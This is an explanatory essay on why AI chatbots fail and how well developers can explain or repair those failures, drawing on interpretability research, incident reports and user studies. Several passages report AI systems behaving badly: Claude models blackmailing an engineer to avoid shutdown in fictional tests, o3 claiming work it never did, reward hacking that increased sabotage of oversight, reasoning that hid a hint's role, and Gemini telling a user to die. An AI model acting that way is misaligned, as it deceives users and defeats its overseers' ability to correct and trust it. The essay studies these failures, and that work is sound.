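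Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a partial explanation, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Using interpretability tools, they identified patterns of internal activity that resemble malicious characters. Strengthening the most important pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in retrained models. On this account, the model has already learned from its pretraining text how a villain talks, and bad examples make it more likely to answer as one. Training on about 200 harmless examples undid the effect of the insecure code.

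Nadaf's experiments on a smaller open model support the idea. Blocking a "persona" component throughout training cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random component of the same size had no effect. But blocking the persona component also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the original contrast. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the supposedly harmless educational version.

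Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. In their experiments, misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training examples, and weakened as the questions became less similar. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. The effect was about half as strong when the same content came as code instead of advice. If they are right, the failure would be much less mysterious, because a developer could estimate before training which questions it will affect. But the method ranks questions, so a developer would still need some reason to suspect the dataset.

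Even the quick repair is in some doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again and realign them in repeated cycles. It is unclear whether a similar quirk contributed to OpenAI's repair with 200 examples.

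*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) still treats it as an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so far. The proposed explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. The team retrained eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in which behaviours had become worse. The paper also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some repairs only hid the problem. The repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

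Companies don't deliberately train chatbots on insecure code, and most of these experiments used artificial data. When the training data was written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or became slightly incoherent. In a more realistic test, a model learned to exploit loopholes in the scoring of real coding tasks. This didn't produce broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. Ordinary users are therefore unlikely to encounter broad misalignment, but developers have good reason to check behaviour unrelated to what they have just trained.

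### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A model might still lose its strange weaknesses if it became good enough. The board game Go is a favourable test case because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and programs can practise against themselves indefinitely. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it didn't play Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then gradually surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't react until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

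KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: many rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained against the repaired program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

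This is strong evidence that great skill doesn't remove odd weaknesses by itself. It is also a clearer example than the misspelled "strawberry" of a patch that fixes the known cases but misses similar ones. It is weaker evidence of how often such a weakness matters, since an opponent playing normal Go would hardly ever find the ring by chance. The attackers found it by training a program to look for it. The closest parallel in chatbots is jailbreaking.

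### Repairs that reach beyond the test

The best evidence that refinement can fix more than the cases it targets comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.

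Kutasov and colleagues first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations that closely resembled the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Yet training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

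They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faces none itself, gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in the broader audit. Training on a large set of made-up stories about AIs that behave well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

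Anthropic concluded that its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model using tools on its own fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a story would act. That conclusion guided some of this work. Adding tools to the training exercises reduced misbehaviour, even though the exercises could be done without them.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5 show a similar pattern. The older o3 had sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't, so OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, broken tools and questions about missing images during training, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't help. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5 in tests with broken tools, and from 87% to 9% in tests with missing images. AbstentionBench, a public test of questions that have no proper answer, is less like the training, and the share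 of these questions that the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. AbstentionBench may be harder, but we would also expect these results if the training had worked best on the situations it covered.

Despite Anthropic's success, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results show that training can carry over to very different situations if developers find the right data, but Lindsey's remark suggests that they often don't find it.

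Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. So a newer version can be worse in ways that matter, even at a company that has worked on deception for years. In April 2025 OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts and released the sycophantic GPT-4o, but this time it held the model back. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

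### Do new failures arrive faster than old ones leave?

Nobody seems to have measured how often refinement replaces odd failures with new ones. Queen and Zou retested only already published failures, so their method can't count new ones. The cases in this section can't be used to estimate that rate either. They are well known because they were striking, and the public wouldn't know about a fault that OpenAI or Anthropic fixed before release without announcing it.

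Counting new failures would also be difficult, because the number found depends on how hard people look. Staff counted the goblins only because one researcher happened to notice a few. What counts as one failure is also unclear. Goblins, gremlins and pigeons could be three tics or one, and the attacks on the repaired Go programs could be new weaknesses or the old one. A simple count would also ignore severity, since a tic about pigeons and blackmail would each count as one failure.

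Developers could partly determine whether refinement removes failures or replaces them by running the same broad audit, with equal effort, on every release and publishing what got worse as well as what improved. OpenAI already does some of this. GPT-5's main model was significantly better than GPT-4o at refusing help with illicit activities, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI judged the latter violations low in severity. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so monitoring is less likely to catch any misbehaviour that remains.

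In the cases with before-and-after figures, the faults developers targeted usually became much rarer within months, which supports the optimists' view of known failures. Side effects are harder to count because developers usually find only those they thought to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and it had no reason to test for mentions of goblins.

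## How far can anyone explain why a model failed?

Suppose a chatbot answers a question in English and puts a Thai greeting in the middle of a sentence. An engineer might find a fault in the software that runs the model. Someone else might find that training had encouraged the habit, as OpenAI found with the goblins. A researcher might trace which components inside the model produced the greeting. Or the user could ask the chatbot why it did that. These are different kinds of explanation, and they differ a lot in what a developer can do with them.

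The Thai greeting that some Claude users may have seen in August 2025 is a real example of a failure caused by a software fault.

### Three bugs in the software around Claude

A model only computes probabilities for the next token. Other software routes each request to a server and picks a token from those probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults in this software made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025.

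| Fault | Began | What users could see | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | Corrected from 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed by 2 September |
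| A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong ones | 25 or 26 August | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed from 4 September |

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had found the root causes. That was 38 days after the first fault began and about two weeks after the investigation opened.

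The complaints were hard to interpret partly because the first fault was rare, initially affecting 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A thousand-question test routed the same way would have sent about eight questions to the wrong servers. Even if Claude got all eight wrong, its score would have dropped by less than a point. The score of a model that is 80% accurate typically varies by more than that by chance from one set of a thousand questions to another. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's usual evaluations missed what users were reporting.

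The fault also affected users unevenly. Once one request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the same exchange would probably go there too, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Both groups' reports were accurate. On 29 August a routine change in how servers shared traffic made the first fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. By then three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which looked like random decline. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

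Once engineers find a software fault, they can explain it in detail. Anthropic could name the affected models and dates, estimate the share of misrouted requests, and reverse the faulty changes. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. This is about as good an explanation as a user can get, although it came too late for anyone who had already relied on a bad answer.

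But the third fault surfaced because engineers had correctly explained and fixed an earlier one. In December 2024, they noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they worked around the problem. They later traced it to parts of the computation running at different numerical precision. In August 2025 they fixed that and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the shortcut for finding probable tokens, and that bug now began affecting users. The bug came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

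### What a cause in training leaves open

When a fault comes from training, the developer can remove a reward signal or filter the data, and can expect other models trained the same way to have the same fault. But the developer usually can't predict which conversations the fault will appear in.

Hallucination is a good example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Without the chat format, the model guessed "Pickleball", much as a pretrained model will guess a stranger's birthday. When asked the same thing in the chat format, it apologised and declined to answer, because later training had taught it not to guess as a chatbot.

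A developer can tell from the contrast which stage of training to work on, but the contrast doesn't explain why the finished chatbot still invents some answers and not others. When the team asked it for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own members, it said it couldn't confidently name one. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The same training produced both answers, so the difference has to come from how the model handled the two names.

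### Tracing a made-up answer inside the model

The team used a method called circuit tracing to find that difference. They trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of the first one's computation. Its 30 million units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or unfamiliar names. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the second model, they test it by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original and checking whether the answer changes as they would expect from the graph.

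Researchers found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to be active by default in any chat. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while the names the model recognises activate "known answer" features that suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

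Karpathy's name had activated some of these "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. On this account, the familiar name suppressed the default response, and the model, lacking the right title, gave a plausible one, that of a famous paper on deep learning. When the researchers weakened the features enough, the model declined to name a paper.

This predicts something more specific than the theory about rare facts does. If the mechanism is common, models should invent more about the obscure details of well-known people than about complete strangers, because they are more likely to keep to the default response when asked about a stranger. A user could therefore check a chatbot's claims about a famous scientist's minor papers with particular care. But one case is weak evidence for a general rule. A better test would ask a model matched questions it can't answer about famous and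 obscure people, and count how often it guesses.

How to fix the failure is less obvious. A developer could weaken the "known answer" features everywhere, but the model would then be less likely to answer questions it can answer correctly. When the team weakened these features on a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming the sport.

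Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts covered many behaviours besides hallucination, from rhyming to medical diagnosis, and the team doesn't estimate what share of hallucinations it could explain. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The team often had to change features far more than they vary naturally to get an effect, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They take this to mean they had found only part of the circuit.

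Researchers can also find mechanisms that aren't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem because many of its methods, including some that intervene in the network, can give plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against serious alternatives. The Batkin experiment provides stronger evidence than a graph alone because it changed the original model's answer in the predicted direction, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms that would have the same effect.

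Tracing can still reveal things that even full knowledge of the training would not. Anthropic had trained one version of Claude to cater to the known biases of reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes, whether or not it suited the dish. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this version answered "Chocolate". The researchers knew the cause because they had trained the behaviour in, but when Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer, they found that the features representing reward-model biases contributed only weakly. Ordinary cooking-related features contributed most. The team was also surprised to find that the bias features were active in every chat, including those where no bias was relevant.

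### Are single neurons understandable?

Circuit tracing studies an imitation of a model because most researchers had come to believe that the model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Neurons are the small units that do much of a model's computation, and each was thought to mix several unrelated concepts. If researchers could interpret individual neurons, they could study the model directly.

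In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata estimates that this is true of roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

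Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view as part of an Anthropic research programme. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. That looks like an arbitrary mixture until you notice that the program is John the Ripper, the author is John, and the neuron's contribution in both cases is the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. (This isn't the counterpart of Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neurons and not of occasions.)

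Understanding a model's parts may not make a particular wrong answer easy to explain. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, report that a model needs few of its neurons at any moment. In the one model tested this way, they kept only the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the specialised blocks that handle each token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the same rise in error is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token. If a researcher has to account for all of those neurons, explaining an error could get harder as models grow, even if each neuron has a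 clear job.

The neuron work may be more useful for checking repairs than for explaining single answers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only asked such a model questions might well have concluded that the repair worked. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in retrained models. In both cases the auditor can compare the model before and after training, which is a big advantage over starting from one strange answer.

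### Asking the model

The easiest way for users to get an explanation is to ask the model, but its answer can be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a non-technical account of its circuit-tracing work, gives a simple example. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If someone asks how it got 95, Claude describes the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

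Claude's explanation works as an arithmetic lesson but would be misleading as a guide to an error. If Claude had answered 85, a developer relying on the explanation would suspect a mistake in carrying the 1 and look for a step that Claude never performed.

Even the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers can misrepresent how it reached the answer. Anthropic compared such steps with Claude's internal activity on a few problems. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, it internally represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hard problem and a wrong hint about the answer, it sometimes started from the hint and chose intermediate steps that would lead there. The written reasoning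 looked like a derivation but left out the hint's role in producing the answer.

The experiment with the hint is the stronger evidence because the researchers could see the suggested answer shaping the steps that were supposed to justify it. In the other experiment, the missing trace could mean that no calculation took place or that the tools didn't capture it. Anthropic acknowledges that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Neither result shows how often a model's stated reasoning is inaccurate, since both are demonstrations on chosen problems. The square-root example shows that stated reasoning can also be accurate.

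A developer can still use a model's explanation of its error to decide what to test. If Claude attributes its error to a misleading sentence in the prompt, the developer can delete the sentence and try again in a minute, and the result is better evidence than the explanation. Developers may be getting fewer such leads, however, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

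### The Gemini reply that Google called nonsensical

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the difficulties of ageing adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and ended with "Please die. Please." He said the message scared him for more than a day, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. His sister, who was with him, worried about what such a message could do to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

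Google told CBS that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. "Non-sensical" is an odd description of a message that was fluent and addressed directly to its reader. Google also gave none of the kinds of explanation above. It didn't say whether the cause was in the servers, the training or the model's handling of that conversation, and "action" could mean anything from a new filter to retraining. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reported that Google had disabled the conversation and was still working to identify the root cause.

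Some Reddit users suspected that the student had manipulated Gemini into the reply. Reddy denied doing anything to provoke it, and Google didn't answer CBS News' questions about whether such manipulation was possible. The marketing news site PPC Land collected posts from users who had continued the conversation and received similar messages. One of them said this happened quite often if the user's message ended with a stray space, and that waiting a while or switching accounts stopped it.

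A stray space would be a valuable clue if it held up, because engineers can test for it. But the evidence comes from screenshots and social media posts by users who joined the conversation after the abusive message was already in it. Gemini may have continued in the same vein whatever caused the first message. The hard question is why a conversation about homework produced that message at all.

Google doesn't seem to have published an answer since. In July 2026, the *Incident 845* page in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, still listed only two news reports, both from 2024, and gave no cause. Google may have found a cause without publishing it.

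In October 2026 it apparently happened again. Sky TG24's *Il caso dell'Ai di Gemini che ha istigato al suicidio uno studente* (2026) reports that Gemini suggested suicide to a computer science student preparing for an exam, and mentions the similar reply of two years before. This doesn't show that Google's 2024 repair failed, because Google had replaced its models several times in between, and two reported cases among a vast number of conversations don't give a rate. But without a published cause for the first reply, people outside Google can't tell whether the second came from the same fault, a new one with similar symptoms, or something in that conversation.

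### What is an explanation worth after the event?

Developers can often fix a fault without explaining it. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, much as OpenAI had rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o. Rolling back a chatbot can't eliminate hallucination, because every earlier version also hallucinated.

Patching around a fault is riskier than fixing its cause. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround worked for about eight months, and problems began when engineers removed it because they believed they had found the real cause. If nobody fully understands a patch, the developer doesn't know what else depends on it. That matters little for a product that stays the same, but companies change their chatbots often.

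An explanation of a failure is most useful when it includes a condition that someone can check before the next failure. There is no such condition in a general statement like "models sometimes produce nonsense." Anthropic, for example, can monitor whether a request has gone to the wrong kind of server. In principle, a developer could also check whether a model's "known answer" features are only weakly active and, if so, have it search for the fact instead of recalling it, but nobody has shown that this would work reliably.

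None of this limits what failures may still come. Anthropic's three bugs overlapped in time but had different causes, and fully understanding the routing error would not have helped anyone predict the Thai characters. Interpretability researchers have hoped to do more than explain faults one at a time. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems, including in models not yet built. testingthewaters welcomes Goodfire's results on neurons but notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

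In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their own method was far from that aim. They thought it might catch some problems by luck but would very probably miss computations that matter for safety. They wrote that finding nothing wrong with a model should only slightly reduce anyone's suspicion that it was dangerous.

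## Do unexplained failures matter to ordinary users?

Most people couldn't say why their phone drops a call, but they use it anyway. They know roughly how often it fails and how much trouble a failure causes. An optimist can argue that the same is true of chatbots. Most chatbot errors do little harm, since users notice them, ask again or never act on the answer. Someone who gets a bad recipe wants fewer bad recipes, not an explanation of which features inside the model caused the mistake. On this view, users should care how often and how badly a tool fails, and leave the causes to its developer.

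### When is it worth checking an answer?

Optimists argue that using an answer without checking it is worthwhile if the benefit is greater than the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer costs the user $5, the average loss is 10 cents per answer, and almost any benefit outweighs that. If a wrong answer costs $50,000, the average loss is $1,000 per answer.

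Suppose a check costs $20 per answer and catches 90% of errors. If an error would cost the user $50,000, the check reduces the average cost per answer from $1,000 to $120, which includes $20 for the check and $100 for the errors it misses. If an error would cost $5, the user spends $20 to save an average of 9 cents. Checking every answer saves money only when an error would cost more than about $1,100.

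This calculation doesn't take into account why the errors happen. But knowing the cause can save money if it helps the user decide which answers to check. Suppose it lets the user identify a tenth of the answers that contains 90% of the errors. Checking only those answers costs $2 per answer on average and catches 81% of all errors (90% of 90%). The table gives the average cost per answer of checks and errors combined.

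| Loss from a wrong answer | Check nothing | Check everything | Check the suspicious tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.10 | $20.01 | $2.02 |
| $500 | $10 | $21 | $3.90 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $30 | $21 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $120 | $192 |

On these assumptions, relying on the warning sign is the best option for losses between about $120 and $10,000. Many questions about tax, rental contracts and car repairs probably fall in that range. For smaller losses, not checking at all is cheaper, and for larger ones, checking everything is cheaper, whether or not anyone understands the errors. If the answer saves the user only $30 worth of time and the loss is $50,000, none of the three options is worthwhile, and the user is better off doing the work another way.

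Users can catch some AI errors, such as invented court cases, without knowing why they happen. In Mata v. Avianca, in 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist by looking it up.

Averages leave out some of what matters to users, though. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but most households would much rather lose the $1,000. Also, the person who saves time may not be the one who bears the loss. If a landlord has a chatbot draft an eviction notice, a mistake in it may harm the tenant.

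### How people guess where a model will fail

To use this arithmetic, people also need to know the error rate for their own kind of question, which they usually have to guess from answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as maths, law and logic. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

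People didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the team looked for pairs that would prompt revisions. It then trained a small language model to predict the revisions and used the predictions to simulate how well people would judge eight models. The simulated user relies on a model only when confident enough that it will be right. Misplaced trust counts more heavily as the required confidence rises, under the same formula as OpenAI's proposed scoring rule for tests.

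When the simulated user required 50% confidence, GPT-4 scored 0.569 out of 1, and the other seven models scored between 0.466 and 0.528. At 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, slightly below the others' range of 0.381 to 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can trust larger models too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. GPT-4 was still the best of the eight models at 90%, it trailed only slightly at 99%, and each score came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are also long out of date, and the participants generalised from a single answer, whereas regular users have seen hundreds of answers.

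The reasoning behind the study has held up better. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. This model can do more than one limited to arithmetic, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with all calculus. The user will then get wrong answers to problems they would never have given the weaker model. Something similar happened with a real model, Llama-2 70B, which kept track of which soccer player was in which position in one problem but failed on another with almost the same wording.

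Users misjudge where a model will fail because they expect it to fail where a person would. Somebody who can solve hard calculus problems can nearly always solve easier ones. If users knew why a model failed at the easier problems, they might also know when to expect it. Without an explanation, they have to rely on their experience of people. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which models are reliably correct, which suggests that this experience is a poor guide.

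### What the model knows and the user doesn't

Users also have to judge each answer they get, and experiments suggest they are bad at it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read a model's answer with its explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

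The team also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. On discrimination, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues used for agents, this confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers got very little of it from the text.

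Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reading carefully didn't work well as a check either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

People became less confident in an answer when it began with "I am not sure", so the researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer could make this change without explaining any failures. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so the experiment doesn't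 show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use.

It is less clear that users can rely on a current model's own statement of how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six frontier models on one narrow task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right. Models may well do better on ordinary factual questions, where some now often decline to answer.

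Following even a well-calibrated warning can mean discarding or checking many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time and uses its confidence to cut that to 5%, but has to discard more than half of its valid answers to do so. Out of 100 answers, the user would be left with fewer than 38 right ones and about 2 wrong ones. The warning would have flagged about 60 answers to remove 23 errors. That is far more than the suspicious tenth in the table, and a user who had to check all 60 might stop bothering.

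### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Chatbots already give reasons for their answers, and two experiments have tested whether this helps people who can't easily verify an answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

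*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Again, half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some people saw the reasoning that the AI, DeepSeek R1, wrote before answering, or a summary of it. Others saw arguments that a different model wrote afterwards, either just for the answer or both for and against it.

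| Experiment | What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
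| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both experiments, a one-sided explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources worked better. They raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points, even though people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time. (People accepted wrong answers from Theta so readily because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

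An explanation that persuades people whether the AI is right or wrong can still be useful if the AI is usually right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have raised the share of questions people answered correctly from about 63% to 72%. But people would also have caught fewer of Theta's mistakes and felt more confident in the mistakes they accepted.

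In the 2026 experiment, people who saw written reasoning accepted far more right answers than those who saw nothing, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that written reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The benefit of seeing arguments for and against is uncertain, because with 25 people in each group, the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

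People seem to catch errors mostly when an explanation is visibly bad. One of Theta's answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. Participants were better at spotting wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves like this. In the exam experiment, people who found the written reasoning unhelpful accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Those who found it helpful accepted 87%, and 56% of their judgments were correct. If newer models write more coherent explanations, users will lose one of the few signs of error they notice.

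Participants also rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the model's own written reasoning the least helpful. But a different model wrote the argument, so it was not based on how DeepSeek R1 had reached the answer. People evidently judged the explanations by how satisfying they were.

These participants saw reasons why an answer was supposedly right, but no explanation of why the model tends to go wrong, which could have told them where to expect errors. Neither experiment tested a warning such as "this model often invents papers by well-known scientists", which might help people much more because they could compare it with their own question.

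### What users say about errors

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people took part. According to *What 81,000 people want from AI*, unreliability was the most common worry, mentioned by 26.7%. Jobs and the economy came next at 22.3%, followed by loss of human autonomy at 21.9%.

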